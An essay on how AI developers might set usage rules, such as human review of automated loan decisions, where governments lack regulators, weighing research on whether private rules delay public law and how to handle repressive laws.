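Estonia and the United Arab Emirates are poor tests of what would happen where regulation is absent. Estonia is in the EU and has the AI Act, while the Emirates have money and a government with firm views on what a chatbot should say. A country with no credit regulator may have nobody who can judge a developer's proposal for lending. Its finance ministry might ask OpenAI to drop human review so that lending grows faster, or to favour a state bank.

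Weak governments could bargain better as a group. Neighbouring countries could share a small team of specialists and ask for one set of lending rules. A developer could also publish every agreement so that other countries could request the same terms. These steps would reduce the advantage of rich governments but would not help citizens whose own government is the problem.

### Do company rules delay public ones?

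All of these approaches except following only local law let a company act before a legislature does, which could make the legislature less likely to act at all. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in experiments on environmental policy with voters, activists and government officials. Even modest voluntary programmes by companies made all three groups less eager for strict government regulation.

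In the experiments described by Malhotra (2019), people first gave their views on a strict measure, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about companies that promised to regulate themselves, and gave their views again. The promise was either weak (containers with 30% recycled content) or strong (70%), and either half of the companies or all of them joined.

The researchers used the results to simulate political contests over regulation. Supporters of regulation won 68% of them when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry made a weak promise, and 4% when it made a strong one. The number of companies involved mattered more than how much they did, and Malhotra concluded that greenwashing by a whole industry may be effective.

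This result complicates the case for common rules among developers. Shared rules prevent users from avoiding restrictions by switching developers, but if attitudes to AI work in the same way, universal adoption also reduces demand for a law the most. Suppose every large developer required human review of loans but none checked whether lenders complied. Applicants would gain little, yet officials might believe the industry had dealt with the problem.

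The experiments measured support for environmental rules, so they don't show that company rules have delayed any AI law. Their findings also matter less where the main obstacle is a shortage of staff, as in Bangladesh, because stronger public demand would help only if it led to a budget for hiring. Still, a finance ministry could use OpenAI's rules as an excuse not to hire inspectors.

Economic theory also suggests that the effect depends on the state. Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models companies, activists who can organise boycotts, and a regulator. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. Where no regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to prevent or end boycotts, which benefits the activists and costs the companies money. A company has little reason to head off a law that nobody can pass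 or enforce. The risk of delay may therefore be greatest in countries such as Nigeria or Brazil, where authorities are starting to act against technology companies.

Some crowding out might be good. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reviews research suggesting that self-regulation can benefit society by lowering transaction costs. But the gains may be smaller than those from public regulation, and they depend on companies making a genuine effort.

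Developers could respond to the risk of delay by giving officials the information they need to write a law, which would be better than leaving applicants unprotected until one arrives. For example, a developer could publish how many lenders in each country use its models, how often it finds unreviewed decisions and what complaints it receives. Malhotra also suggested that outside bodies should audit companies' promises and publish their findings. If auditors reported that most lenders ignored the review requirement, the company's rule would strengthen the case for a public one.

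Governments could also supervise private rule-makers instead of replacing them. Ball (2025) proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that governments authorise and oversee private bodies that certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Several bodies could compete, which might let them adapt their rules faster than a single regulator could.

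The proposal concerns the most advanced models and is a poor fit for the lender's country. A state that can't staff a credit regulator would also struggle to oversee private certifiers. Where courts are the only public institution that can act against a developer, citizens would lose a lot by giving up the right to sue. Ball limits the protection mainly to lawsuits over injuries and losses, and leaves consumer protection and civil rights laws in place unless lawmakers choose otherwise, but the lender's country may lack those laws too.

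### Defaults that give way

A developer could also reduce the risk that its rule discourages a government from making its own by promising to withdraw the rule once a public one exists. For example, a developer that requires human review of loans could state that it does so because the country has no rule on the subject, and describe what kind of law would replace the requirement. Officials would then know that they could take back the decision, and the developer would find it harder to treat a temporary measure as permanent.

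Suppose the country passes a law that lets lenders reject people automatically but allows applicants to appeal to a new credit office. If the developer drops its review requirement when the law takes effect, and the office has no staff for two years, applicants will have neither protection during that time. The developer should keep its requirement until the office is hearing appeals. If the law only allows automatic approval of loans under US$20, the developer can change the default at once because there is no office to wait for.

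This is an uncomfortable amount of power, because the developer would be judging whether a government's institutions work. The developer could reduce that power by naming a simple test beforehand, such as whether the office has published its first decisions. A regional body or a local university could confirm that the test had been met.

Developers should also set aside a default only for a published rule. The Global Network Initiative distinguishes binding laws from informal pressure, which is often less transparent. If a minister calls a developer and asks it to let a particular bank skip human review, the public can't see or contest the request. The developer should refuse until the government publishes the exception.

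### When the public rule is repressive

The hardest case is a government that fills the regulatory gap with a law that harms its citizens. Suppose the law orders lenders to reject anyone who belongs to an opposition party. A developer that had promised to defer to public rules would then have to help punish people for their politics. It should refuse, even if it loses the market. OpenAI's red line against persecution supports refusing, and advocates of due diligence would agree.

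A law against criticising the president is less clear-cut. If the developer obeys, its model stops writing certain leaflets but can still help with medicine, homework and business. Refusing may lead the government to block the service, which would end that help too, as Indonesians lost Grok's harmless uses in January 2026. Declining to write a leaflet also differs from rejecting a loan on political grounds, because the user may find another way to write the leaflet, whereas a model that rejects the loan carries out the punishment itself.

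Obeying such a law can also cause harm outside the country, because other governments may ask for the same treatment and a restriction trained into the model can affect users abroad. A developer that decides to obey should therefore use a filter limited to that country, tell users what it has withheld, and keep the restriction out of the model's training.

Even notifying users may fail, because a government can ban the notices too. A developer that complied would be hiding censorship from its own users, and would have to decide whether giving them access to everything else justifies the deception. People who care about free expression could reasonably disagree about that. OpenAI's commitment to tell ChatGPT users about legal omissions implies that it should withdraw the affected feature, or the whole product, before it agrees to hide the omissions.

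### What several positions could accept

Supporters of all five approaches could accept measures that inform people without restricting them. A developer could publish the rules that differ between countries and the reason for each, such as a law, an agreement with a government or the company's own choice. It could require businesses that build on its models to pass on notices about legal restrictions, which would close a gap in OpenAI's current approach. It could also publish enforcement figures by country and set a date for reviewing any rule it adopted because no law existed.

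Most supporters, except those who would follow only local law, could also agree on a better definition of human review. The reviewer should have enough time to read the application as well as the model's recommendation, and be able to overturn the result. Rejected applicants should get a reason and a way to correct mistakes. Since a lender could show the developer a good procedure and then ignore it, the developer would need to audit some lenders or take complaints directly from applicants.

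The measures would have to work in the languages people use. A notice in English is not much use to a borrower who reads only Bengali, and a model that treats applicants fairly regardless of surname in English might not do so in Swahili. Testing every language would be expensive, so developers could start where their models already make or influence many decisions about people.

Some rules could reasonably stay fixed everywhere. A block on sexualised images of strangers and a ban on rejecting borrowers because of their ethnicity both prevent serious harm and place little burden on everyone else. A requirement to review every US$5 loan may not do both, so the developer should leave more room there for local preferences and law.

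These measures don't settle what a developer should do when a legitimate government chooses less protection than the developer wants. Suppose an elected parliament, after open debate, allows lenders to reject applicants automatically with no appeal, because it expects cheaper credit to help more people than mistaken rejections will hurt. Those who would follow local law or negotiate with governments would let the lender go ahead. Those who want a worldwide minimum would keep the human review, and supporters of due diligence would first ask how badly the rejected applicants would suffer. If a survey then found that most citizens disagreed with their parliament, supporters of public input would have to choose which to follow.
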